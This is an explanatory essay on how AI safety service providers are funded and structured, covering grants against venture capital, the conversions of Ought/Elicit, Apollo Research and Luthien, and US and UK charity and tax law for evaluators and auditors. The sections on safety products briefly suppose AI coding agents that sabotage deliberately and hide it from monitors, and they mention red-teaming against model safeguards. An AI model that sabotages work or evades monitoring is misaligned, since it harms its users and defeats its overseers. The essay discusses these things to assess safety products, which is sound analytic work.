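Illinois could adopt much of the Gujarat arrangement with a fairly small amendment. The state already divides its administrative costs among large developers, and it could add the cost of their audits to those charges and assign the auditors itself. Six developers with $2 million annual audits would pay $12 million a year in total, the same as if each hired its own auditor at that price. The state would need staff who can tell a competent auditor from a poor one, or it could choose from California's register once that exists. For each developer, it would also need several qualified auditors that do no other business with that developer. If only one firm qualified, the developer would know in advance which firm would audit it and could start offering that firm other work.

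## Raising money to grow

Large developers in Illinois will need auditors from January 2028, and providers have to hire and train those auditors before collecting any fees. A donor-funded provider would pay for this with a grant, then look for another when the money ran out. A company can sell shares to investors, spend the money on staff and computing power, and pay for later growth from its revenue.

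### Grants and investors' capital

Manifund argues that companies grow large more easily because they can reinvest what they earn. Suppose every $1 million a company spends brings in $1.3 million the next year (an invented figure). After five years of reinvestment, its budget is $3.7 million. A nonprofit that started with the same $1 million would have to ask donors for $1 million every year just to stay the same size. Most start-ups never get this far. In *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, an early essay in favour of safety start-ups, Eric says that donors' generosity doesn't limit a company's growth, but warns that any company backed by venture capital has a fairly low chance of success.

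Investors may also decide faster than donors. Marius Hobbhahn (2026), who runs Apollo Research, guesses in *The case for AGI safety products* that venture capital moves much faster on average. He expects automated safety research to be able to use $10–100 million of computing power in 2026 or 2027. Once a method works on a small scale, money would be the main constraint, so a six-month wait for a grant would delay the research by six months. But donors aren't always slow, as Coefficient Giving's large commitments in August 2026 show.

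The number of trusted grantmakers also limits how much organisations can raise. Manifund expects funding in the field to grow a hundredfold and doubts that the number of grantmakers can grow as much. If one grantmaker can responsibly place $20 million a year, placing $100 million a year takes five grantmakers and placing $10 billion takes 500. Donors could make larger grants instead, since assessing a $70 million grant doesn't take 70 times as long as assessing a $1 million one. But this favours organisations that grantmakers already know. Start-ups without revenue face a similar problem because they have to win investors' trust.

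A company can also pay its staff partly in shares. Suppose an engineer accepts a lower salary in exchange for 0.5% of a company worth $40 million. Her shares are worth $200,000. If the company's value rises to $400 million without the sale of new shares, hers will be worth $2 million. A nonprofit would have to raise money from donors to pay a comparable bonus. The shares may also end up worthless. At an evaluator, shares give staff a personal interest in keeping large customers happy.

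### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund, which had been about to pay for the Altruistic Agency's expansion, granted roughly $32 million to AI safety projects in about six months of 2022. Its money came from the people behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that November. Other organisations also lost grants they were counting on, and hundreds of millions of dollars expected for work on the long-term future never arrived. Grantees that had already received money had to consider whether FTX's creditors might demand it back.

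FTX had also bought shares in Anthropic. Its bankruptcy administrators later sold those shares to other investors, and Anthropic kept the original investment. Money raised by selling shares is therefore safer than a grant if the investor or donor goes bankrupt. However, a start-up still waiting for FTX's money would have lost it, just as a grantee did.

Coefficient Giving is so dominant that the field is still exposed to one donor's decisions. Even without a collapse, grants can vary widely from year to year. One example is Ought, a research nonprofit that studied how AI could help people reason. Its tax filings, collected in ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, show donations of $4.7 million, $1.8 million, $0.8 million and $5.0 million in four successive years. Ought could keep its staff through the lean years only because it had saved money from a good year.

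A start-up can approach many more investors than there are AI safety donors. But those investors might all lose interest at once if AI shares fell sharply. Donors who hold such shares would also have less to give, so neither model offers much protection against a slump in the AI industry.

### Is company form worth more than a tax deduction?

In the United States, a donor who pays a 37% tax rate can give $100 of pre-tax income to a charity. If she used the same income to support a company, she would pay tax first and have $63 left. The charity therefore gets about 59% more (100 ÷ 63 ≈ 1.59).

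Manifund thinks other advantages of company form could easily outweigh this. Its example is a company that has an extra 10% chance of growing tenfold. If the company otherwise stays the same size as the nonprofit would have been, its expected size is

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9,

which is a gain of 90%. In general, for a tax rate *t*, an extra chance *q* and growth by a factor *M*, company form wins when

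*q*(*M* − 1) > 1/(1 − *t*) − 1.

If the company grows tenfold, the extra chance has to be at least 6.5%. If the extra chance is 10%, the company has to grow at least 6.9-fold. Manifund assumes the 10% without giving evidence for it, so other assumptions are worth testing.

| Assumption changed | Gain from the tax deduction | Gain from company form |
|---|---|---|
| None (Manifund's figures) | 59% | 90% |
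| The donor's tax rate is 24% | 32% | 90% |
| The extra chance of growth is 5% | 59% | 45% |
| Only half of the enlarged company's work helps with safety | 59% | 40% |
| Company form also adds a 35% chance of closing | 59% | 55% |
| Good done rises with the square root of size | 26% | 22% |

The last row matters most for services with few users. Hiring ten times as many engineers won't do ten times as much good if there are only enough useful projects for three times as many. Size is a better measure of the good done by a monitoring product that thousands of businesses could use.

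Two more points favour the company. Some foundations are willing to fund companies, and the deduction gives a nonprofit no advantage with them, because a foundation has the same amount to spend whoever receives it. A nonprofit that grows tenfold also probably takes much of the money from other safety projects, while most of what investors put into a company would otherwise have gone elsewhere in the economy. But nine times out of ten, the founder in Manifund's example gets nothing in return for giving up the deduction. A donor with 50 projects can accept that risk more easily than somebody with one.

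### Three organisations that became companies

#### Elicit

Ought built Elicit, an AI tool that finds research papers and extracts information from them. In *AMA*, an online question session, Ought said it asked researchers who used Elicit to donate, and that it might launch commercial products later. Then, in September 2023, it sold the intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation, also called Elicit, and transferred most of its staff there.

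The board said in a statement that the sale would let Elicit raise money and expand, and that Ought's shares in the new company made the sale a good financial decision for the charity itself (Ought, 2023). Three directors with no interest in the new company made the decision, with advice from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation. Until May 2023, only months before that decision, Ought's chief executive alone could elect directors and vote on a sale of substantially all its assets. The charity then passed these powers to its board, according to a tax filing reproduced by Siviq. The change was important because a charity whose staff are about to work for the buyer needs somebody else to negotiate the price.

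Elicit raised $9 million in its first round. Ought had received about $13.2 million in donations over the previous six years. In February 2025, Elicit raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million. By then, it reported more than 400,000 monthly users.

It is less clear what happened to the grant money. Ought's net assets fell from $5.7 million to $2.0 million in the year of the sale, mostly because of a $3.5 million entry labelled as a reversal of the previous year's contributions. Ought probably returned this money to one or more donors, since nearly all of its assets had been cash, meaning it had already received the contributions, and the filing lists no grants to others. The entry gives no reason for the reversal.

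Ought's balance sheet does not list its Elicit shares. At Elicit's 2025 valuation, each 1% of the company that Ought held would have been worth about $1 million on paper. Ought expected to do very little for some years, but said it might resume work if Elicit made money for its investors. Ought's former donors own none of these shares, but any profit from them would go to a charity with the purpose those donors had supported.

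#### Apollo Research

Apollo Research announced its conversion on 20 January 2026. It said that demand for its research and model testing was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It also expected AI safety to become a large market, which it wanted to help shape. A new product team would start with software that monitors AI coding agents, and the research team would keep growing, funded partly by donations.

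The venture fund 50Y led the investment round, and Macroscopic Ventures, which also makes grants, took part. An outside firm valued Apollo's intellectual property, and the company bought it from the nonprofit at that price. Apollo had been telling foundations since 2023 that it might convert. When it announced the change, it had not decided the nonprofit's future, but it intended to spend the nonprofit's remaining funds on its purposes, such as building the field of model evaluation.

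Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director" who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, known for his forecasts of AI progress. It will add a second such seat if the board grows to six. At either size, the other directors can outvote the mission directors two to one.

#### Luthien

Luthien, a smaller organisation, converted to a for-profit in 2026, partly because it had joined Seldon Lab, a start-up programme that accepts only for-profits. Luthien also complained that grants arrived too slowly. Businesses were rapidly adopting coding agents, and it wanted to ship products quickly enough to influence that market. It had less to give up than an established charity because it was still waiting for the US tax authorities to decide whether donations to it were tax-deductible.

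Luthien contacted everyone who had supported the nonprofit and dealt with each grant separately, but did not publish the terms. The new company did not have to buy any intellectual property, because the founders had assigned theirs directly to it.

The shares held by Luthien's founders carry seven votes each. If all other shares carry one vote, the founders keep a majority of the votes as long as they own more than one eighth of the company, the point at which their votes equal everyone else's. This protects Luthien's purpose only if the founders stick to it. The charter also allows an outside body to appoint a director to protect the mission, but Luthien has postponed that appointment and set no deadline.

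### What the new companies sell

Goodfire, an interpretability company, announced the largest of three recent funding rounds in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* in February 2026. Link (2026) announced another in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, and Krishnan (2026) announced the third in *Series A*. Companies write these announcements to impress customers, so they are better evidence of what a company sells than of how well its products work.

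| Company | Money raised in 2026 | What customers get | Closest link to severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfire | $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion | Tools to understand, correct and monitor models, and to extract scientific findings from them | Finding out why a model behaves dangerously |
| Gray Swan (Link) | $40 million | Red-teaming, and software that blocks harmful actions by AI agents | Stopping people from bypassing a model's safeguards |
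| Vals AI (Krishnan) | $40 million, at a valuation of $400 million | Tests of how well models do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors | New tests of hacking ability and of AI that improves AI |

The three raised $230 million in total. Two companies that mainly measure how well AI products work raised the same total in early 2026. LMArena compares the quality of models' outputs (SiliconANGLE, *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation*, 2026), and Braintrust monitors AI products in use (SiliconANGLE, *Braintrust lands $80M funding round to become the observability layer for AI*, 2026). Investors seem willing to fund this kind of work without a safety mission.

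Sales are growing fast, by the companies' and investors' own accounts. Krishnan reports that Vals AI's revenue was eight times its revenue for all of 2025. Madrona, one of Gray Swan's lead investors, says in *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* that Gray Swan's annual recurring revenue grew more than tenfold in two quarters. Neither gives dollar amounts, and tenfold growth is much easier from $100,000 than from $10 million.

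### Do customers pay for work on severe risks?

Gray Swan comes closest. Its testing appears in 11 recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests. Wing Venture Capital's *Investing in Gray Swan* attributes developers' demand partly to system cards, which require evidence that somebody has tested the model against misuse. Businesses buy from Gray Swan to stop attackers from stealing data through their AI agents. A technique that makes a model reveal a customer list may also make it explain how to build a weapon, so work for either kind of buyer can help with work for the other.

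The software may do less than its buyers hope. CyberMaterial reports that vendors at a large security conference said their customers mostly used such tools to watch for problems, and that no one had successfully used them to block attacks on a large scale.

Vals AI's customers mainly want to know which model to use. In *Investing in Vals*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) explain why their venture capital firm invested, and they discuss legal research, financial documents and the cost of choosing the wrong model. Vals AI released its tests of hacking and self-improving AI with the funding announcement. According to Sacra's *Vals AI Benchmark Fragmentation Risk*, the company earns money from private tests and live scoring, and uses public benchmarks to build trust. Its tests for severe risks may therefore be a kind of advertising. That could still be good, because businesses that buy tests of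 legal work would be paying for a public good. But Vals AI could drop the risk tests without losing the product its customers pay for.

Goodfire, whose partners include the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft, is harder to classify. It says it halved a language model's rate of invented answers and, with the company Prima Mente, found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease. Neither achievement makes a catastrophe much less likely, but a method that can locate the cause of an invented answer inside a model might also locate the cause of deliberate deception.

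Hobbhahn's case for safety products depends on this kind of transfer. He argues that future systems will probably be scaled-up versions of current ones, and that some problems many customers will pay to solve resemble the most dangerous ones. An agent that deletes a company's database by mistake might leave traces similar to those of one that sabotages it on purpose. If so, a safety company can learn from thousands of ordinary failures how to catch the rare severe one. He thinks monitoring is the most promising product, but says this "has not yet been verified in practice." He acknowledges that people who expect progress on safety to come mainly from theory would reject his first assumption.

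A monitoring company could test the second assumption by measuring how often its product catches accidental damage and how often it catches sabotage that an agent has been told to hide. If it caught 95% of the accidents but only 30% of the sabotage (invented figures), customer satisfaction would be poor evidence that the product protects against severe risks.

One commenter on Hobbhahn's essay had a different worry, that better monitors make AI more reliable for businesses and therefore more profitable, which could speed up its development. Hobbhahn replied that monitors would probably make some commercial uses more productive, but were unlikely to advance the most capable models, which hundreds of people at the developers already work on full-time. This is a good reply about research progress but a weaker one about money, because developers can spend higher profits on training larger models.

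### Whether investors change an organisation's purpose

Hobbhahn described the danger in a comment on Eric's essay, two years before Apollo converted. A company might set out to test the most capable models because they are the riskiest, then notice that few developers build such models, while many businesses would pay for tests of ordinary applications. Each step away from the original plan would be easy to justify as necessary for growth. By then, some of its investors and staff would have joined only for the product.

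Valuations add to this pressure. If investors value companies at ten times annual revenue, Goodfire would need $125 million a year to justify its $1.25 billion valuation. If five frontier developers each paid it $5 million a year, it would still need $100 million from other customers. Investors also need their few successes to make up for many failures. If nine of a fund's ten equal investments return nothing, the tenth has to return more than ten times its cost for the fund to profit. A small, stable company that serves a few developers well would therefore disappoint investors.

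The best-known example of a changed purpose is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 gives its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", without the word "safely", which an earlier version had included. A missing word is weak evidence of a change in behaviour, and a developer that needs billions of dollars for computing power is under much more pressure than a testing company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* describes a coalition of more than 60 organisations that resisted OpenAI's restructuring and wanted to keep its charitable assets in public service. The OpenAI Foundation kept formal authority over the company and a 26% stake.

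Elicit's history is more relevant to service providers, but it doesn't clearly show that investors caused the company's change in direction. Open Philanthropy's *Ought — General Support (2020)* attributes a $1.6 million grant to the relevance of Ought's research to AI alignment. By 2025, Elicit was planning to expand from academic research into decision-making for businesses generally. The company says its mission is the same as Ought's, and better reasoning could help people manage AI. But Ought began moving from alignment research to a literature tool while donors were funding it, so the investors may only have accelerated the change.

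Apollo hasn't followed the path that Hobbhahn feared, at least in its first ten months as a company. It sells monitoring for coding agents, but it has also kept publishing on deceptive AI and agreed to assess OpenAI's models from the inside. Goodfire reportedly refused to sell to OpenAI for more than four times its February valuation, so its investors don't seem to have forced a quick sale either. The investors may just have expected a higher price later.

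The legal scholar Weiss (2026) argues that profit caps often fail, especially when investors have strategic goals or can benefit indirectly. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists the AI developer Anthropic among the investors in an earlier round. If a developer owned part of its own evaluator, it could gain far more from a lenient report than from any dividend, and a cap on dividends wouldn't change that.

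Defenders of companies reply that donors distort organisations too. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, a conversation published by Chen, Oliver Habryka of the online forum LessWrong calls philanthropy "one of the most cursed games". Nonprofits can drift towards work that sounds good to funders, and one that disagrees with its field's dominant donor may have no other source of funding. This is plausible, but well-documented cases of distortion by donors are harder to find than cases involving investors, perhaps because a nonprofit has no reason to announce that it changed its plans to suit a donor. Luthien changed its legal form because of a funder's rules, but the funder was a start-up programme and Luthien says its purpose stayed the same.

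Investors' influence is harder to undo than donors'. A nonprofit that dislikes a donor's demands can refuse the next grant and shrink, but a company usually can't make a shareholder leave. Founders should therefore find out whether a safety product will sell before they choose a legal form. Hobbhahn suggests that a funder could pay for six months of exploration, then treat the money as an investment if the founders start a company or as a donation if they start a nonprofit.

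## What the law requires of each model

A company can sell a safety service once it has registered, but a provider that wants tax-deductible donations must first convince the tax authorities that its work is charitable. In the United States, the decision can depend on what the provider charges, who its clients are and who pays the rest of its costs. In the United Kingdom, price matters less for charitable status, but value added tax (VAT) can add 20% to a client's bill.

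### When a service counts as charitable in the United States

Section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code exempts organisations from income tax if they pursue certain purposes, including charity, education, science and testing for public safety. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Organizations organized and operated for religious, charitable, scientific, testing for public safety* (2019) sets out the tests that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) applies. An organisation's founding documents must limit it to exempt purposes, and its main activities must serve them. The Supreme Court held in 1945 that one substantial non-exempt purpose disqualifies an organisation, regardless of how much good its other work does.

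Teaching is an exempt purpose in itself. A nonprofit that runs a course on AI safety can charge students what it costs, provided the fees don't exclude most of the people it is meant to serve. Scientific research qualifies if, for example, the organisation publishes its results or does the work for the US government. Ordinary product testing and equipment design don't count as research under the regulation. Repairing websites, building databases and recruiting staff are also ordinary commercial services, so a nonprofit that provides them needs some other basis for qualifying as a charity.

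A charity must also serve the public rather than private interests. Insiders, such as its founders and directors, may receive reasonable pay but no share of its earnings. Outsiders may benefit only incidentally. The IRS's *Disqualifying and Non-Exempt Activities, Inurement and Private Benefit* (2025), a staff guide without the force of law, explains that an incidental benefit is an unavoidable by-product of helping the public and is small compared with the public's gain. For example, the IRS exempted a group that preserved a lake for public recreation, although this also helped lakefront homeowners. It refused to exempt a group of residents who planted trees and collected litter on their own block.

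### Selling services to other charities

In *Rev. Rul. 72-369* (1972), the IRS refused to exempt a nonprofit that wrote training manuals, recruited staff and gave management advice, even though it served only 501(c)(3) organisations and charged them only what the work cost. The IRS reasoned that consulting for a fee is normally a business, and that charging the full cost "lacks the donative element", meaning that the clients receive no gift.

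A year earlier, the IRS had exempted a nonprofit that managed investments for universities (*Rev. Rul. 71-529*, 1971). The universities controlled it and paid less than 15% of its costs, while grants from independent charities covered most of the rest.

The leading court case is the United States Tax Court's *B.S.W. Group, Inc. v. Comm* (1978). B.S.W. planned to find consultants for small groups that worked on rural health, housing and job skills and could not afford full-time staff. Its officers took no pay. It expected $18,000 in income, all from fees, and $16,050 in costs, leaving a surplus of about 11%. The court agreed with the IRS that this was a commercial business. It counted four things against B.S.W.: possible competition with ordinary firms, the lack of donations, fees that never fell below cost, and clients that were not all 501(c)(3) organisations. The court reached this conclusion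 "with some reluctance" and was troubled by B.S.W.'s claim that no commercial firm wanted the work, which B.S.W. had made too late for the court to consider.

The law gives no exact figure for how far below cost a price must be. The IRS's *IRC 501(c)(3)*, a training text from 1986, says that a discount of 10% to 15% is too small and that it must be well above 15%. It measures the discount from the provider's own costs, not from the market price. For example, the IRS would not exempt an insurance pool that charged charities almost 50% less than commercial insurers but still covered its costs.

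The table applies these sources to an agency that serves only 501(c)(3) organisations. In this example, an hour of engineering costs the agency $100 to provide, and a commercial firm would charge $200 for it.

| Price per hour | Discount from the agency's cost | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | None | Not charitable, although the price is half the market rate |
| $88 | 12% | Not charitable, because the discount is too small |
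| $50 | 50% | Probably charitable, if donors pay the other half |
| $14 | 86% | Charitable, on much the same terms as the universities' investment service |
| Free | 100% | Charitable, if donors pay for everything |

The effect of donated goods on the discount depends on who gives them. If an unconnected company gives the agency computing power, its market value counts as part of the agency's cost. If the clients give it, the value doesn't count, because the IRS treats the donation as another payment for the service. Suppose each hour costs the agency $80 in cash and uses $20 of donated computing power, and the agency charges $60. The discount is 40% if an unconnected company donated the computing power, but only 25% if the clients did.

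These rules are old but still in use. MSK's *IRS Rules That Providing Consulting Services to Nonprofits at Cost is Not an Exempt Purpose*, a law firm alert, describes IRS letters that applied them about forty years later. A 2017 article in The Tax Adviser lists much the same factors as the B.S.W. court, plus the relationship between the provider and its clients.

The IRS is strict because Congress changed the law in 1950 to address exempt organisations running businesses with an unfair advantage over competitors that paid tax. If serving charities cheaply were enough to qualify, any purchasing co-operative with charitable members could claim exemption. But the rule discourages providers from charging the full cost, as critics of free services recommend. A provider that wants to do so should usually form a company, unless its work is educational or scientific.

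### An engineering agency for safety nonprofits

The agency described in the table would look a lot like B.S.W., since it would sell outside labour to organisations too small to employ their own. To be exempt, it would need grants for a large part of its costs, and it would be safest to accept only 501(c)(3) clients. The 1986 text describes an organisation of this kind, which advises charities on running their programmes, charges them much less than cost, and gets most of its money from foundations and the public. It could qualify even though its clients don't control it.

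Limiting clients to 501(c)(3) organisations would rule out some of the best uses of a free agency, such as helping volunteer groups and independent researchers or maintaining tools that nobody owns. The Altruistic Agency helped individuals as well as organisations, and an American version would need another charitable purpose for its work with individuals. It could argue that it was doing scientific research if its engineers helped run safety experiments and published the code and results. It could also argue that its work was educational if experienced engineers taught researchers to build their own tools, though neither argument covers fixing a company's website.

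Starting as a business can also count against an organisation seeking tax exemption. In *Asmark Institute v. Commissioner* (2011), the United States Tax Court denied exemption to a nonprofit that had taken over a for-profit company's work helping farm retailers comply with regulations. It did so partly because the nonprofit was essentially the same business as before and all its clients were for-profits. A commercial AI safety company that reorganised as a nonprofit but kept its customers and prices could expect similar difficulty getting an exemption.

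### Free testing for a profitable developer

A nonprofit that tests models for free is unlikely to be mistaken for a commercial business, but it may be giving a valuable service to a company that could afford to buy it. In *Rev. Rul. 68-373* (1968), the IRS refused to exempt a nonprofit that tested new drugs for manufacturers, which needed the results to win approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Scientific journals were free to publish the results, but the IRS regarded the tests as a service to the manufacturers. The tests also didn't count as "testing for public safety", because a drug awaiting approval is not yet a consumer product.

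Ten years later, the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 78-426* (1978) treated the safety certification of shipping containers the same way. Certification mainly helped shippers avoid delays at ports, and the people at risk from unsafe containers were mostly transport workers. The IRS had exempted an organisation that set safety standards for equipment on pleasure boats, but it distinguished that case because the general public uses such equipment. By this reasoning, a chatbot used by millions of people is more like the boat equipment, and an unreleased model is more like the unapproved drug.

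The closest case to AI auditing is the United States Tax Court's *Quality Auditing Co. v. Commissioner*, decided in 2000. A trade association for the steel construction industry ran a programme to certify firms that make steel parts for buildings and bridges. It first hired a for-profit company to do the audits, but the company would not spend enough of its fees on training auditors. The association set up a nonprofit to replace it, as the theory of contract failure would predict. Dozens of state highway departments came to require the certificate. The court accepted that the audits made buildings and bridges safer, but refused the nonprofit a tax exemption because steel firms paid for the audits in order to win contracts. In addition, the auditors inspected the firms' internal procedures, not the finished structures.

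An auditor that checks whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework, as Illinois will require, does very similar work. If developers choose and pay the auditor, it should expect to be taxed as a business, even if it is a nonprofit and its audits help the public.

The nonprofit steel auditor also argued that it relieved the government of a burden, which is a charitable purpose. The court disagreed, because no law had made the audits a government responsibility or delegated them to the nonprofit. It contrasted this with an earlier case, in which an organisation had relieved the government of a burden by testing and certifying agricultural products. If a state made AI evaluation its own responsibility and assigned the work to a nonprofit, the nonprofit would therefore have a better claim to exemption.

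Private companies or their trade associations paid for the tests in all these cases. A donor-funded evaluator is in a stronger position if it chooses what to test according to the risk to the public and publishes its findings. The developer also learns about its model's faults, but that is hard to avoid when the findings are public. A free, confidential test is harder to defend. If the developer would otherwise have paid $2 million for the same test, the donors would mostly be saving it that money, and the public would learn nothing.

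Two other rules affect evaluators that claim to do scientific research. An organisation doesn't qualify as scientific if it does research only for the people or companies that created it, unless those creators are 501(c)(3) organisations. An evaluator that a developer set up to test only that developer's models would fail this rule. An organisation also doesn't qualify if it keeps the rights to much of what its research produces and won't share them with the public. This is a problem for evaluators that keep test questions secret so that developers can't train models on them. They may need to publish enough of their methods and results to show that the secret part is small, or rely on another charitable purpose.

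Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition of private foundation* (1972), organisations that do "testing for public safety" are not private foundations, whoever funds them. But Section 170 of the tax code, which lists the gifts that donors can deduct, leaves this purpose out. An evaluator that needs deductible donations should seek to qualify as scientific, educational or charitable instead.

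### Tests on a charity's income

#### Public support

Every 501(c)(3) organisation is either a public charity or a private foundation. Private foundations pay a tax on their investment income and face stricter rules on dealings with insiders, and other foundations must supervise grants to them more closely. Service providers therefore normally want to be public charities. Section 509 of the tax code, enacted in 1969, provides two main ways to qualify by income.

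One US test for public charity status requires a charity to get at least a third of its support over five years from the public. Money from governments and most other public charities counts in full, but each other donor's money counts only up to 2% of the charity's total support. The calculation excludes fees the charity earns for services that carry out its exempt purpose.

Suppose a provider receives $5 million in donations over five years, of which $4 million comes from one private foundation and $1 million from public charities. Only $100,000 of the foundation's money counts, so public support is

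($1,000,000 + $100,000) ÷ $5,000,000 = 22%.

A provider that gets less than a third of its support from the public may still pass at 10% or more if it actively seeks other donors and can show, for instance, that its board represents the public. This fallback is important to AI safety organisations because they often depend on one or two large donors. New charities get five years to build wider support, provided they can reasonably expect to do so.

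The second way counts fees, so it is more useful to a provider with many paying clients. The provider must get more than a third of its support from fees for exempt services and from donations by people and organisations that aren't major donors or insiders. It can get no more than a third from investments and unrelated business. Fees from one client count only up to $5,000 or 1% of the year's support, whichever is greater. If a provider has 20 clients that each pay $50,000, its income is $1 million, but only $10,000 from each client counts, so its public support is 20% and it fails. With 40 clients paying $25,000 each, its public support would be 40% and it would pass.

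A provider that sells to a handful of frontier developers could therefore fail this test even if its services were educational or scientific.

#### Unrelated business

A charity may run a side business, but it pays tax on the profit if it runs the business regularly and the business is unrelated to its exempt purpose. According to an IRS letter, needing the money for charitable work doesn't make the business related to that work. Suppose a safety charity builds ordinary websites for companies, charges $200,000 a year and spends $150,000 on the work. After a standard $1,000 deduction, it owes 21% corporate tax on $49,000, or $10,290. If this business became its main purpose, the charity would lose its exemption.

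Charities can owe unrelated business income tax even when the business helps their members. In *New Jersey Council of Teaching Hospitals v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2017), a charity gave its member hospitals access to group purchasing and debt collection. The firms supplying these services paid the charity to run and promote the programmes, and the United States Tax Court ruled that the payments were taxable. A safety charity that negotiated cheap computing power for research groups and took a commission from the supplier would risk the same result.

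Income from research for the US federal or state governments is exempt from unrelated business income tax. An organisation that mainly does fundamental research and makes the results freely available can also exclude its other research income. Neither exclusion covers routine product testing, which the IRS doesn't regard as research.

### Starting inside another charity

A project can avoid waiting for its own tax exemption by finding a fiscal sponsor, an existing 501(c)(3) organisation that accepts donations for it. In one common arrangement, the project is legally part of the sponsor, which employs the project's staff and signs its contracts. In another, the project is a separate legal entity, and the sponsor makes grants to it. Sponsors usually keep a percentage of the donations to cover their costs.

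Under a 1968 IRS ruling, a sponsoring charity may give money to an organisation without exempt status if the charity controls how the money is used and keeps records showing that it went to charitable purposes. The sponsor must therefore be able to refuse a payment that the project's founder wants to make. The project's work must also fit the sponsor's own purposes, so an ordinary consulting business doesn't become a charity by having a sponsor.

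Sponsorship suits a six-month trial of a free engineering service because the founder doesn't need her own board or tax application. But if the project is part of the sponsor and the sponsor goes bankrupt, creditors may claim money that donors meant for the project. Before raising any money, the founder should agree in writing with the sponsor on how the project can leave and who would then own its software.

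### What a Delaware public benefit corporation must do

A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) is an ordinary taxable company with a few extra duties. (In California, a "nonprofit public benefit corporation" is usually a charity.) Delaware introduced the form in 2013 and made it easier to adopt and abandon in 2020. A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit, such as reducing the risks from advanced AI. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit.

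The law doesn't say how much weight the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) should give to the interests of shareholders and the public. Suppose a PBC loses $1 million a year on a test for dangerous capabilities. Its directors can keep the test for the public's sake or drop it for the shareholders' sake. Either decision meets their duty to balance these interests if they are informed, have no personal interest in the outcome, and don't do something that no person of sound judgement would approve. PBC directors may therefore put safety ahead of profit, but the law rarely requires them to.

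Only shareholders who own at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a company worth $400 million, that is an $8 million stake. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Customers, former donors and people harmed by a bad test can't sue under this rule, though they may have other claims.

A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted the public benefit. Unless its charter says otherwise, it doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it. Since 2020, the board and the holders of a simple majority of the voting shares have normally been able to remove the public benefit from the charter, so a founder may be unable to keep it once investors hold a majority.

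Founders can add protections that the law doesn't require. Luthien's charter allows for an outside director, and both founders signed pledges, as directors and officers, to follow its mission. Such terms can matter more than the PBC label, so a customer or donor should read the charter to see who can enforce or change them.

### How foundations can fund companies

A US private foundation may give money to a company if the money pays for charitable work. The foundation must look into the company beforehand, sign an agreement on how the company will spend the money, and collect reports. For example, a foundation might pay a commercial evaluator to build a test that anyone can use.

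A private foundation can also lend money or buy shares through a *programme-related investment* (PRI). Under section 4944 of the tax code, in force since 1969, the investment's main purpose must be charitable, and making money can't be a significant purpose. Political work can't be a purpose either. Under the regulations, an investment looks like an ordinary one if an investor interested only in profit would probably accept the same terms. But a PRI that unexpectedly makes a large profit doesn't lose its status for that reason alone.

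Suppose a start-up needs $1 million to develop a public tool for detecting sabotage by AI agents. A bank would charge 10% interest, but a foundation lends it the money at 2%. The start-up saves $80,000 a year in interest, and the foundation can lend the money again once it is repaid. This loan could well qualify as a program-related investment (PRI). Buying shares in a popular security company at the price venture capitalists pay is much harder to justify as a PRI, even if the company calls itself a safety company.

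Private foundations must generally spend about 5% of their investment assets each year on charitable purposes, and a program-related investment (PRI) counts towards this. When the borrower repays the principal, the foundation has to spend or reinvest that amount charitably, on top of its usual minimum. A foundation can also put endowment money into an AI safety company as an ordinary investment. That doesn't count towards the 5%, and the foundation may owe a tax if the investment is risky enough to endanger the foundation's charitable work.

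### When a charity becomes a company

A 501(c)(3) organisation must permanently dedicate its assets to exempt purposes, and if it closes, it can't distribute them to its founders or members. Donors received tax deductions for funding those assets, so taxpayers in effect paid part of the cost. If a nonprofit could give its software to its founders' new company, the founders would own something that others had paid for as charity.

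When a charity's work moves to a new company, the charity usually sells its assets to the company at a fair price and keeps the proceeds, as Apollo Research did. It then spends the money on its original purposes or gives it to another charity. Donors' terms for unspent grants still apply, so the company can't take those grants without reaching an agreement with the donors.

Under Section 4958 of the tax code, an insider who gets too good a deal from a public charity, such as a service priced too low, owes a tax of 25% of the excess. An insider who doesn't correct the deal in time owes a further tax of 200% of the excess. Insiders include anyone who had substantial influence over the charity in the previous five years, their close relatives, and companies in which they hold more than 35%.

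Suppose a founder's company pays $3 million for software worth $5 million. The excess is $2 million, so the first tax is $500,000 and the second could be another $4 million. Directors who knowingly approved the sale may also owe a tax, capped at $20,000 for the whole transaction. An independent valuation and a vote by directors with no stake in the company considerably reduce the risk of these taxes.

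State attorneys general also protect charitable assets. In California, a charity must normally notify the attorney general at least 20 days before selling substantially all its assets, and the attorney general can challenge the sale in court. Nobody has a comparable duty to protect the stated benefit of a Delaware public benefit corporation.

### Charities and their trading companies in the United Kingdom

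In England and Wales, the Charities Act 2011 defines a charity as an organisation with only charitable purposes that benefit the public. The Act set £5,000 a year as the income above which a charity generally has to register with the Charity Commission. A charity set up as a charitable incorporated organisation must register whatever its income, because it doesn't exist until the Commission registers it. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own laws and regulators.

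*Part 3* of the 2021 series on a free software agency predicted that such an agency would have difficulty registering, since charities that mainly provide services to others are unusual. But a software agency for charities could adopt a purpose on the Act's list, promoting "the effectiveness or efficiency of charities", which gives it a clearer legal basis in England than in the United States. It would still have to show that it benefits the public, and it could charge fees as long as they didn't exclude poor people from that benefit.

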